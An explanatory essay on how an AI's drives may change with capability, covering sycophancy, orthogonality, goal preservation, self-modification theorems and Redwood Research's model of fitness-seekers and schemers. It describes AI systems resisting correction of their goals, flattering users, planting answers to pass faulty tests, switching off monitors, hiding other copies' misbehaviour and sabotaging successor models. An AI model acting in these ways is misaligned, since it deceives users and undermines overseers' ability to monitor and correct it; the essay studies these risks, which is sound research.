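# Theories of how an AI's drives and preferences change as its capability grows

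## What would a theory of an AI's changing drives have to explain?

AI developers shape what a system will pursue indirectly, by choosing which behaviour to reward in training. Training leaves the system with drives, which are internal dispositions that push its behaviour toward some kind of outcome, whether or not the system can describe them. How these drives change as systems become more capable is a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Writers on the question draw on decision theory, evolution and human psychology, and more recently on experiments with language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. No theory can yet predict how a particular system's drives will change.

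A chat assistant trained to be helpful might also pick up a drive for approval. In most conversations the two drives lead to the same behaviour, because a good answer both helps people and pleases them. They conflict when someone asks for comments on a bad business plan. A drive to help would favour pointing out the flaws, while a drive for approval would favour praise. If the developer then builds a far more capable successor by the same methods, the successor could be frank, or it could be much better at pleasing people, perhaps in ways its predecessor could not have tried. A theory of changing drives would have to predict which of these would happen and explain why.

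OpenAI ran into a mild version of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model had done well in standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it; only some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

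Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users sycophancy, though they do not all mean the same thing by the term. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites two researchers who replaced it with "agreeableness bias" between drafts of one paper. The behaviour alone does not show its cause. A model may agree with a mistaken user because it has a drive for approval, because the text it learned from is full of polite agreement, or because it treats the user's statement as evidence. As models come to know more than their users, they should defer less to users' knowledge, but a drive for approval might not weaken.

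### How training leaves drives that nobody wrote down

A language model takes in text and calculates which word is likely to come next. The calculation depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the first stage of training, in which an automatic procedure feeds the model text and adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether it made the correct output more or less probable. After billions of repetitions the model produces sensible text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers. Finally, the model writes its own answers, and the developers rate them and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI rates answers partly on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users.

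The developer supplies text, examples and ratings, and the training procedure finds weights that score well, but no one enters a goal at any point. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that even a system trained on a reward may not take that reward as its goal. It may instead come to pursue a proxy, something that went along with success in training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, use a biological example to explain proxies. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a squirrel that hoards nuts without planning for winter. Evolution could produce an urge to hoard far more easily than a brain that understands winter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training likewise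 strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, and that a crude impulse to flatter may be easier for training to produce than a considered wish to do people good.

Another difficulty would remain even if training produced only careful planners. The training data do not distinguish between the aim of helping people and the aim of getting them to say you helped. When raters like the helpful answer, an assistant with either aim gives that answer and gets the same score, so training does not push the assistant from one aim to the other. When raters prefer a pleasing mistake, the assistant that seeks approval scores higher.

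Many mixtures of drives can therefore produce the same good behaviour in training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another page of the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and most likely it has several such preferences at once. They describe its behaviour as a balance between these preferences that also depends on the AI's intelligence and surroundings. Their argument does not establish which mixture any actual model has, and their reading of chatbot flattery as a squirrel-like impulse is a conjecture.

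### Drives, preferences and utility

A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another, and it appears in what a system chooses or in what it states. These can conflict, as when a model states that honesty matters more than politeness but then praises a bad business plan. A drive is whatever inside the system pushes it toward an outcome, and researchers have to infer it.

A goal is terminal if a system wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the system wants it as a means to something else. One assistant might seek approval for its own sake, while another might seek it because satisfied users keep coming back and it can then help them more. The two could behave identically in ordinary conversations, but the second would stop seeking approval once doing so no longer helped it help users.

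Decision theory makes the distinction exact. A utility function $U$ gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose an assistant cares only about approval, assigning a utility of 10 to a pleased user and 0 to a displeased one. It expects flattery to please this user 90% of the time and candour 60% of the time. The expected utilities are 9 and 6, so it flatters. Then it learns that the user distrusts compliments and that flattery would work only 30% of the time. The expected utilities are now 3 and 6, so it becomes candid. An observer would see a more honest assistant, although its utility function has not changed.

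In the standard theory, learning changes expected utilities but not the utility function. In people, experience can also change what they value. Soares and Yudkowsky mention a driver who takes a certain road only to buy groceries and, after a hundred trips, grows fond of the road itself. Whether a trained language model has anything like a utility function is an open question, and it may be better to think of it as a collection of drives with no single underlying ranking.

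### Four kinds of change

A system's capability is the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. The claim that drives change "with capability" can refer to four different events, and researchers can study some of them in experiments much better than others.

A larger model is trained as a separate system from the smaller one it replaces, so its drives may differ because of its size or because the data and rewards were different. Researchers can give both models the same test, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites older work in which larger models were more sycophantic. But size is only a rough measure of capability, and differences in training can have a larger effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how often three small open models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights, did so 68 percent of the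 time, and Tülu 3, with 8 billion, did so 46 percent of the time. SmolLM3, with only 3 billion, was close to Tülu 3 at 43 percent. Such comparisons are also limited to existing models, while the question is about more capable successors.

Further training of one model is easier to study, because some developers publish a copy from each stage. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on such copies. After training on example answers but before training on human preferences, each model already scored at least 92 percent as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came later, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82 to 94 percent during a final stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check. The usual explanation for sycophancy,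 that human raters enjoy flattery, gives no reason to expect this increase.

A mathematical argument supports the usual story. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict people's ratings and then use its predictions as the reward. The second model can learn to score agreement highly, and training against it then amplifies agreement. However, the theorem shows sycophancy rising only when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highly rated ones, which depends on who did the rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. For mistaken moral claims, people in one collection chose the more agreeable answer 23 points more often than the less agreeable one, while people in another chose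 it slightly less often. So the theorem and the mixed results of Yang and colleagues can both be right. Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, and developers have to examine the data to find out which to expect.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed, as it thinks for longer, reads new information or meets new options. Experimenters can vary all of these. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. The models' drives need not have changed; the context may only have altered which of them most influenced the answers. Such experiments are limited by the options they can offer a model. A researcher can describe a situation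 in which the model controls what its users see and hear, but its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it really had that control.

Finally, a system might decide to change itself by editing its instructions, code, weights or training. Researchers call this self-modification, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that today's AIs cannot remake themselves at will, because they understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. As of 2025, Ward knew of no test of whether a model can change its goals by examining them. Experimenters can set up small cases of self-modification, such as letting a model rewrite its own instructions, but these are very different from a system redesigning its own motivation.

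Researchers also disagree about whether capable systems would take the opportunity to improve themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky think they probably would, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. *AI will not want to self improve* (2026) argues that most would have good reason to refuse, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as smarter-than-human AI threatens people. The answer seems to depend largely on whether a system could make sure that its improved version kept the same preferences. If it could, the threat would be smaller and the system would have less reason to refuse.

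### The claim that reflection makes prediction harder

Reflection is when a system examines its own drives and preferences, which may lead it to change them. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that an AI's eventual goals are already very hard to predict from its training. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they argue that reflection multiplies the difficulty, because a system would judge its drives by the drives it already has, and small differences at the start could grow. For example, an alien trying to foresee how early humans' values would develop would have needed to know what those humans liked and also to anticipate which moral arguments their descendants would invent and which of those would persuade people.

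The comparison illustrates the difficulty, but it rests on one species, so we cannot infer from it how contingent reflection would be in a system that learned from an enormous record of human argument about values. Evidence from present models does not settle the matter either. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves warn in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* against assuming that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence.

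They also claim both that nobody can say which goals an AI will end up with and that those goals will almost certainly be bad for people. These claims need separate support, because the second doesn't follow from the first alone. They support the second by adding that only a very narrow range of possible drives would keep an AI on the side of human well-being in all circumstances, so a process nobody can steer would be very unlikely to produce drives in that range. Someone who accepts the unpredictability can still dispute how narrow the range is, or whether training is as hard to steer as they suppose.

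### What "theory of intelligence" means

People who say that a theory of intelligence would help here want more than a definition. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, by Soares and Yudkowsky, defines intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it toward some outcomes, but the definition does not specify which outcomes. Better predictors tend to agree because there is one reality to check their predictions against, but two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Intelligence tests leave the same gap, because a score for how well a system solves problems does not show which problems it would choose to solve.

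We lack an account of how minds work that is detailed enough to predict motivation. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* sketches one for amnesiac patients who repeat the same joke word for word. The repetition suggests that a stable calculation produces the joke. A good account would identify the parts of the brain that carry the desire to spread joy and the desire to seem clever, and trace how both affect the thoughts that arise when a nurse walks in, until the patient settles on one joke. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this with understanding the gears of a car. A mechanic who understands them can make precise predictions while the gears mesh, and can also tell when those predictions will fail, for instance once the teeth have worn down. They believe that science can reach this kind of understanding of intelligence in general, but they are less sure about ChatGPT, which may have no short and complete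 description.

For the assistant with two drives, a theory would have to identify what inside the model produces helping and what produces pleasing, explain how the two compete, and predict how that competition would turn out once the system reasons better and has more options. Researchers have done parts of the first step. Yang and colleagues took questions in which a user states an opinion, paired each with an agreeing and a disagreeing answer, and extracted a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two. Pushing the activity along that direction made all three of their models more sycophantic, and pushing it the other way made them less so. A developer can use such a direction to adjust an existing model, but it doesn't show whether the model has a drive for approval or only a habit of agreeing, or what either would become in a more capable successor.

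## What does the theory of ideal agents say about changing one's goals?

Decision theory predicts that an ideal agent will normally refuse to change its goal. Such an agent has a single utility function and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Changing its goal is one possible action, so the agent compares the future in which it changes with the future in which it doesn't. It scores both with its current utility function, and the future in which it keeps its goal normally scores higher.

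### An AI that counts only titanium cubes

In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page of their online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Suppose it expects to make 100 cubes if it stays as it is. Someone offers to rewrite it so that it values art instead, after which it would make only 5 cubes. Its utility is the number of cubes, so the comparison is simple:

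$$EU(\text{keep}) = 100, \qquad EU(\text{switch}) = 5$$

The AI refuses the change because it judges both futures by how many cubes they contain. Its art-loving successor might be very satisfied with its paintings, but that satisfaction doesn't affect the present AI's decision.

Suppose the person also offers the AI 120 cubes for switching. The AI then expects 125 cubes if it switches and 100 if it does not, so it accepts. Any offer above 95 cubes would be enough if the cubes lasted. But the successor would have no reason to look after them and might melt them down to make a sculpture, so a careful AI would subtract the cubes it expected to lose that way. Ideal agents can therefore change their goals, but only when the change serves the goal they are giving up.

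Greater intelligence does not change this calculation. *Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement, compares the AI to a person who must sell titanium cubes to feed a family. That person would not stop after realising that cubes are boring, unless some other work paid just as well. The AI might become better than people at working out which actions are moral, and be able to pass a written ethics exam, and still choose its actions only by its calculations about cubes.

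### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, his term for a terminal goal. The thesis depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

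One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and that these would move it to act. David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would answer this, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely good at planning without ever forming those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. We might call him irrational, but he could plan the rest of his life perfectly well.

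The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, stresses that the possible designs include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. So we can't infer from the thesis which goals training will produce. We also can't infer that an agent will keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent. That claim needs a separate argument, because all combinations of intelligence and goals would still be possible even if goals changed at random with every gain in intelligence.

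### Why a capable agent would protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These differ from the dispositions that training leaves in a system, because an agent would arrive at them by reasoning about how to achieve its goal. For this reason, Nick Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. He notes that filing a tax return helps most people get what they want, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

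Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, argues that a system has a strong reason to modify itself, because more efficient algorithms would improve its performance for the whole of its future. But a modification that accidentally changed its goals would make it act on the wrong goals for just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely, make its goals explicit and guard them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and takes a suggestion from an arsonist. If the suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy what it had wanted to protect.

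The argument that a system will protect its goals from change holds only if the system can plan ahead and foresee how changes to itself will affect what it does. Its goals must also concern the world rather than just its internal records. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can increase the number without playing. The system must also have a utility function to protect. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to acquire one because inconsistent preferences waste resources, but this is a separate claim about how real systems develop.

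Bostrom generalised the argument in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent will still revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. He considers keeping the final goal even more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, because such an agent can lose one copy and still have another pursue the same goal.

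*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the thesis seems to require only that an agent be minimally rational about means and ends. Someone could then predict some of the agent's instrumental goals without knowing anything about its final goals. Other recent work finds that these predictions require more than minimal rationality. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its whole set of final goals. The same is true of goal preservation. An assistant that wants to give good medical advice has a reason to resist being changed, but if it also wants its developers to be able to correct it, it has a reason to allow the change.

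The strength of an agent's reason to keep its goal also matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses philosopher Dmitri Gallow's formal finding that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. It observes that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep its goal but accept a change to it if resisting would require giving up too much.

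A mathematical model of Omohundro's claims does not settle these doubts. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions and give an agent resources that let it act in them. Under fairly general conditions, the agent takes resources even from regions whose condition it does not care about, because extra resources can only widen its choices elsewhere. It trades with others only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. This is a reply to writers who expect cooperation to make intelligent systems ethical. The model therefore supports the claim about resources, but it assumes that goals are stable, since the agent's utility function is fixed from the start and no action can change it.

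### When an ideal agent would change its goal

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change a final goal. In one, other agents can see its goals and will deal with it only if they trust it. It might then make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Omohundro gives a more hostile version, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could make itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its enemies to deter them.

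An agent may also have reason to change its goals because others care what those goals are, as when someone pays the cube-making AI to like art. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and will almost certainly never matter, the agent may delete it to save space. Omohundro adds an odd case in which a utility function rewards the agent for having a different utility function stored inside the agent. Bostrom also mentions agents that restate a goal after their concepts change, though this need not alter what they want.

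In all these cases the agent's present goal favours the change. People are harder to fit into the theory. Bostrom describes someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Perhaps this person already wants to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or wants the experience of being a parent. Either explanation would make the decision consistent with the theory. But if we can explain any change in values by assuming a suitable earlier goal, the theory gives us little help in predicting which changes people will make.

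### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In the paper's model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that selects an action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real system could do.

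What happens depends on how the agent evaluates its options. A realistic agent gives an action $a$ the value

$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the next step according to the agent's current utility function. The term $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of everything that follows if the agent acts on the newly chosen policy $\pi_{t+1}$, still measured by the current utility function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The realistic agent thus foresees that a modification will change its behaviour, and it judges the new behaviour by its present goal. The AI that compared 100 cubes with 5 reasoned this way.

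An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function, but it assumes that its present policy will stay in control however it modifies itself. When offered the switch to art, it expects to make 100 cubes either way, so it is indifferent. It may accept the offer by chance and then make 5 cubes.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by adopting one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It permanently sets its utility to the maximum and no longer needs to win. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores.

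The main theorem concerns a realistic agent that starts with the best policy according to its original utility function. Handing control to a policy that would act worse in some situation it might meet would lower its expected utility, so the agent never does this. Its next policy is therefore also the best according to the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, as long as its actions remain equally good. An earlier result showed only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, but this theorem covers all optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

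"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified that goal badly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal. If they wanted its goal to develop as it learned, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The agent can also fail its designers with its goal unchanged, for instance by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. In a related result from *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a system never modifies its goals, but its true score falls because it is improving on a proxy.

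The theorem also assumes that the world does not respond to the modification itself, so it does not cover the payment of 120 cubes or an agent that changes its goal to win a partner's trust. In both cases, someone rewards the agent for changing.

Its assumption of perfect choice turns out to be fragile. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that sometimes choose an action slightly worse than the best one. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error such an agent makes in a decision, then up to a constant factor the most value it can have lost by step $t$ is

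$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A modification that will do great harm much later looks only slightly bad today, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent can obtain a value of at most 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01, grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches 10 after about 67 steps.

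Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. An agent that always chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, can lose about 0.2, and this loss does not grow over time. The agent keeps pursuing its nearly correct goal and refuses modifications that look worse by that goal. These results are worst cases for agents with unlimited power to modify themselves and no people to correct them, so a typical agent might do much better. Still, they show that a nearly perfect agent may not preserve its goal, even approximately.

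### Trusting a more intelligent successor

The agents in these models know what each new policy would do. But an agent designing a more intelligent successor could not predict all its decisions, and would have to trust it on more general grounds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, a term it credits to Fallenstein and Soares. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only on what they can prove. They called an agent "tiling" if it would build successors that share its key properties and build similar successors in turn. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A system that could vouch for all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*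 (2013) explains that this makes delegation difficult, because an agent has to approve every judgement its successor might make but cannot vouch even for its own reasoning.

Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But *Embedded Agency* warns that agents who trust their future selves without good reason may put a task off forever. It reports results only for limited decision procedures, such as aiming for an outcome that is good enough. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the problem. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport work with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. They sketch proofs that certain expected-utility agents would not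 prefer to modify themselves. In the first proof, the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so it never has to trust a later self that does new thinking. The second lets the agent decide one situation at a time, but assumes that its separate decisions fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

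### What the theory leaves out

All this work begins with an agent that already has a settled goal. Soares and Yudkowsky contrast their cube-making AI with the mixture of competing drives they expect training to produce. The theory does not predict how such a mixture would change.

Suppose the assistant described earlier, which has a drive to help and a drive for approval, could remove the second. Doing so might raise its expected score for helping people from 60 to 80 but lower its expected score for approval from 90 to 50. If the weights it gave the two drives never changed, the drives would form a single utility function, and the theory would predict that it normally keeps both. But if their influence varies from one conversation to the next, its decision may depend on which drive is stronger when the opportunity comes up. Expected-utility theory shows which choice each drive would favour,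 but it has no rule for deciding between the drives.

Omohundro described a mild version of this problem, in which a robot wants to play both chess and checkers. He expected a self-improving system to settle such conflicts by adopting one utility function, since a system with inconsistent preferences is open to exploitation. The robot therefore has a reason to fix a rate of exchange between chess and checkers. Many rates would protect it equally well, so the argument does not determine which one it would adopt.

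## Which drives does training select, and does the answer change with capability?

Omohundro's robot already wanted to play chess and checkers. A theory of why a system has those drives and not others has to start with its training. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research proposed such a theory, the behavioural selection model. It treats training much as a biologist treats natural selection. Many pieces of processing inside a system influence what it does, and training strengthens some and weakens others. Those most likely to survive training are the ones that lead to actions which help them survive it.

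### From an action to influence in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "cognitive pattern" for any piece of processing that influences the system's actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. It may be as simple as a habit of opening with a compliment or as elaborate as a long-term plan. Drives are one kind. The model is meant to predict which patterns will influence the system's actions in deployment, when it does real work for its users.

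Suppose a language model is trained as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs. Its reward is the number of automatic tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. We can draw the consequences of its actions as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A cognitive pattern leads the agent to write the program in a certain way, which affects the test results and the reward model's score, and so the reward. Training then tends to strengthen the patterns behind highly rewarded actions. Later, the developers examine the agent and decide whether to deploy it. If they do, the patterns that remain will influence its work, and the graph also includes the effects of that work, such as money or power.

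A pattern's fitness is the extent to which the actions it causes in training give it influence in deployment. Suppose a coding task has ten tests, each worth one point, and one is faulty and rejects correct programs. A pattern that leads the agent to solve the problem properly passes nine tests and gets 5 points from the reward model, for a reward of 14. A pattern that leads the agent to write in the answer the faulty test expects passes all ten and also gets 5 points, so its reward is 15 and training favours it. But developers also examine the agent before deployment. If they notice the planted answer and retrain the agent, the pattern may lose its influence, so the fittest pattern would plant answers only where the developers weren't going to check.

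### Three motivations behind the same behaviour

Training responds to the planted answer, not to the agent's reason for planting it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three broad families of motivation that could all be close to maximally fit. They differ in where the agent's ultimate goal lies on the graph.

A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it on the graph, such as reward. It plants the answer to score well. A schemer wants something that comes after deployment, such as the power to pursue a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. It plants the answer because agents that score well get deployed. A kludge is a collection of drives for things earlier on the graph, such as passing tests, tidy-looking code and pleased users. An agent with a kludge plants the answer because it has a drive to see tests pass, and it may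 not think about reward.

Fitness-seekers come in several varieties. A reward-seeker in the usual sense cares about the reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward. But many training procedures strengthen an action at time $t$ in proportion to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

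Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ again discounts later rewards. An agent might therefore care only about the return on its current action. When developers give a single reward at the end of the episode, as they usually do with language models, this agent behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. If they also score individual steps, the agent can gain by raising its current action's score at the expense of other actions' scores. A third possibility is an influence-seeker, which wants to be the one acting in deployment and will give up reward to achieve this.

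### How they would differ in deployment

Suppose a company deploys the coding agent, and the agent finds that it could switch off the software that monitors it. An agent with a kludge would probably keep working, because none of its drives concerns monitoring. It would still plant answers, which is a nuisance, but drives that training fitted to familiar tasks are unlikely to produce a competent plan for an unprecedented one. A schemer would work out whether switching off the monitor now would serve its long-term goal better than waiting. If it were capable enough, it might also try to influence the training of later models.

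The reward-seeker is harder to predict, because there may be no reward in deployment. It might behave as though it were still in training and do whatever would probably score well. Or its drive for reward might weaken once it is sure nobody is scoring it, leaving its other drives with more influence. One reason to expect the first is that an agent that always assumes it is in training never slacks off there by mistaking it for deployment, so it earns slightly more reward. However, this advantage is small if the agent never sees convincing signs of deployment during training.

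Developers could tell some of these motivations apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They would put the agent in an isolated container, offer it real control over its weights and training, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it, since it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, to hide its motives. The test works only if the agent believes the offer, and a reward-seeker has some reason to suspect the developers will interrupt it and train the behaviour away.

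The agent's motivations would also matter if developers used one copy to monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor would gain nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, so it would probably report it. An influence-seeking monitor might stay silent if it expected a report to lead the developers to withdraw every copy, including itself.

These are idealised cases, and Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives. For example, a reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would still fail an honest test, because the immediate reward would outweigh that interest. But it might also sabotage later models whenever it would lose almost no reward by doing so.

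### What decides between equally fit motivations

If the three families earn the same reward, something about the training procedure other than fitness must explain why it would produce one rather than another. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage over a kludge, because training strengthens it on every task. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have such a goal, but a schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If that condition never changes what the agent does during training, the extra reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

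The argument is plausible but speculative. It depends on how training treats processing that doesn't affect behaviour, and Redwood Research offers it as a reason to expect fitness-seekers, not as proof. Developers' choices could push the other way. If developers keep finding reward-seekers in honest tests and training the behaviour away, the remaining motivations may be ones that avoid notice, including influence-seeking and scheming. The agent would then be more dangerous but show fewer warning signs.

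*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gives limited support to the idea that reward can strengthen a motive it does not target. The experiment began with a model that already complied with rules less when it believed nobody was monitoring it. Further training widened this difference, although the reward did not favour scheming. Because the model had this tendency from the start, the result does not show that ordinary training would create it.

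### Why the candidates multiply with capability

The causal graph does not include capability, but we can infer how capability would matter. A system can aim at something only if it represents it in some way. A simple coding agent can have a drive to pass tests, but it cannot seek reward until it understands that something scores its work. To scheme, it must also understand that training leads to deployment and that its behaviour now affects what it can do later. So a more capable system has more possible motivations. The old ones need not disappear, since a good kludge earns as much reward on familiar tasks as before.

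The range of training tasks may also matter. If training covers 200 kinds of task, each with a grader that has its own quirks, a kludge needs a suitable proxy for every grader, and training strengthens each proxy only on the tasks where it is useful. A drive for reward works on all 200 if the agent can tell what each grader will accept. If developers train more capable systems on a wider range of tasks, the advantage of a single goal could grow. This is again an inference, drawn from Redwood Research's point about general goals, and no one has yet measured how strong the effect is.

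*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that several of the most advanced models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader wanted, without any special prompt. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes related behaviour in current systems, which plant answers to tests, train on test data and understate problems in their work. It calls this behaviour still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

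### Reward as a shaper of habits

Before chat assistants were in wide use, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting training to produce reward-seekers. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is thinking about rubbish and bins when the trainer presses the button, so training strengthens that thinking. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never earned reward by thinking about the button, so it has no drive to press it. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it may even refuse to press the button, as an ideal agent would, because doing so could turn it into a robot that cares about buttons instead.

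Turner argues that training can select for whatever gets high reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that want to pass on their genes. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for its proxies. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

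This is largely compatible with the behavioural selection model, in which an agent shaped as Turner describes has a kludge. The disagreement is over whether the kludge would last. Turner expects the drives that form early to shape everything after them, and a system that becomes capable of protecting those drives would have reason to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris look mainly at which patterns would be fittest by the end of training. That is a good guide to the drives a system ends up with if selection is strong and training readily produces new motivations. But if the early drives prevent the system from ever trying a reward-seeking plan, training cannot strengthen that plan, however well it would have scored.

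Turner originally assumed that a system would not yet have learned about reward early in training, when its main drives form, but language models learn about reward from text before anyone starts rewarding them. In his follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he accepts that thoughts about reward could be present from the start, so training could strengthen them. A model may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward from the same text. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

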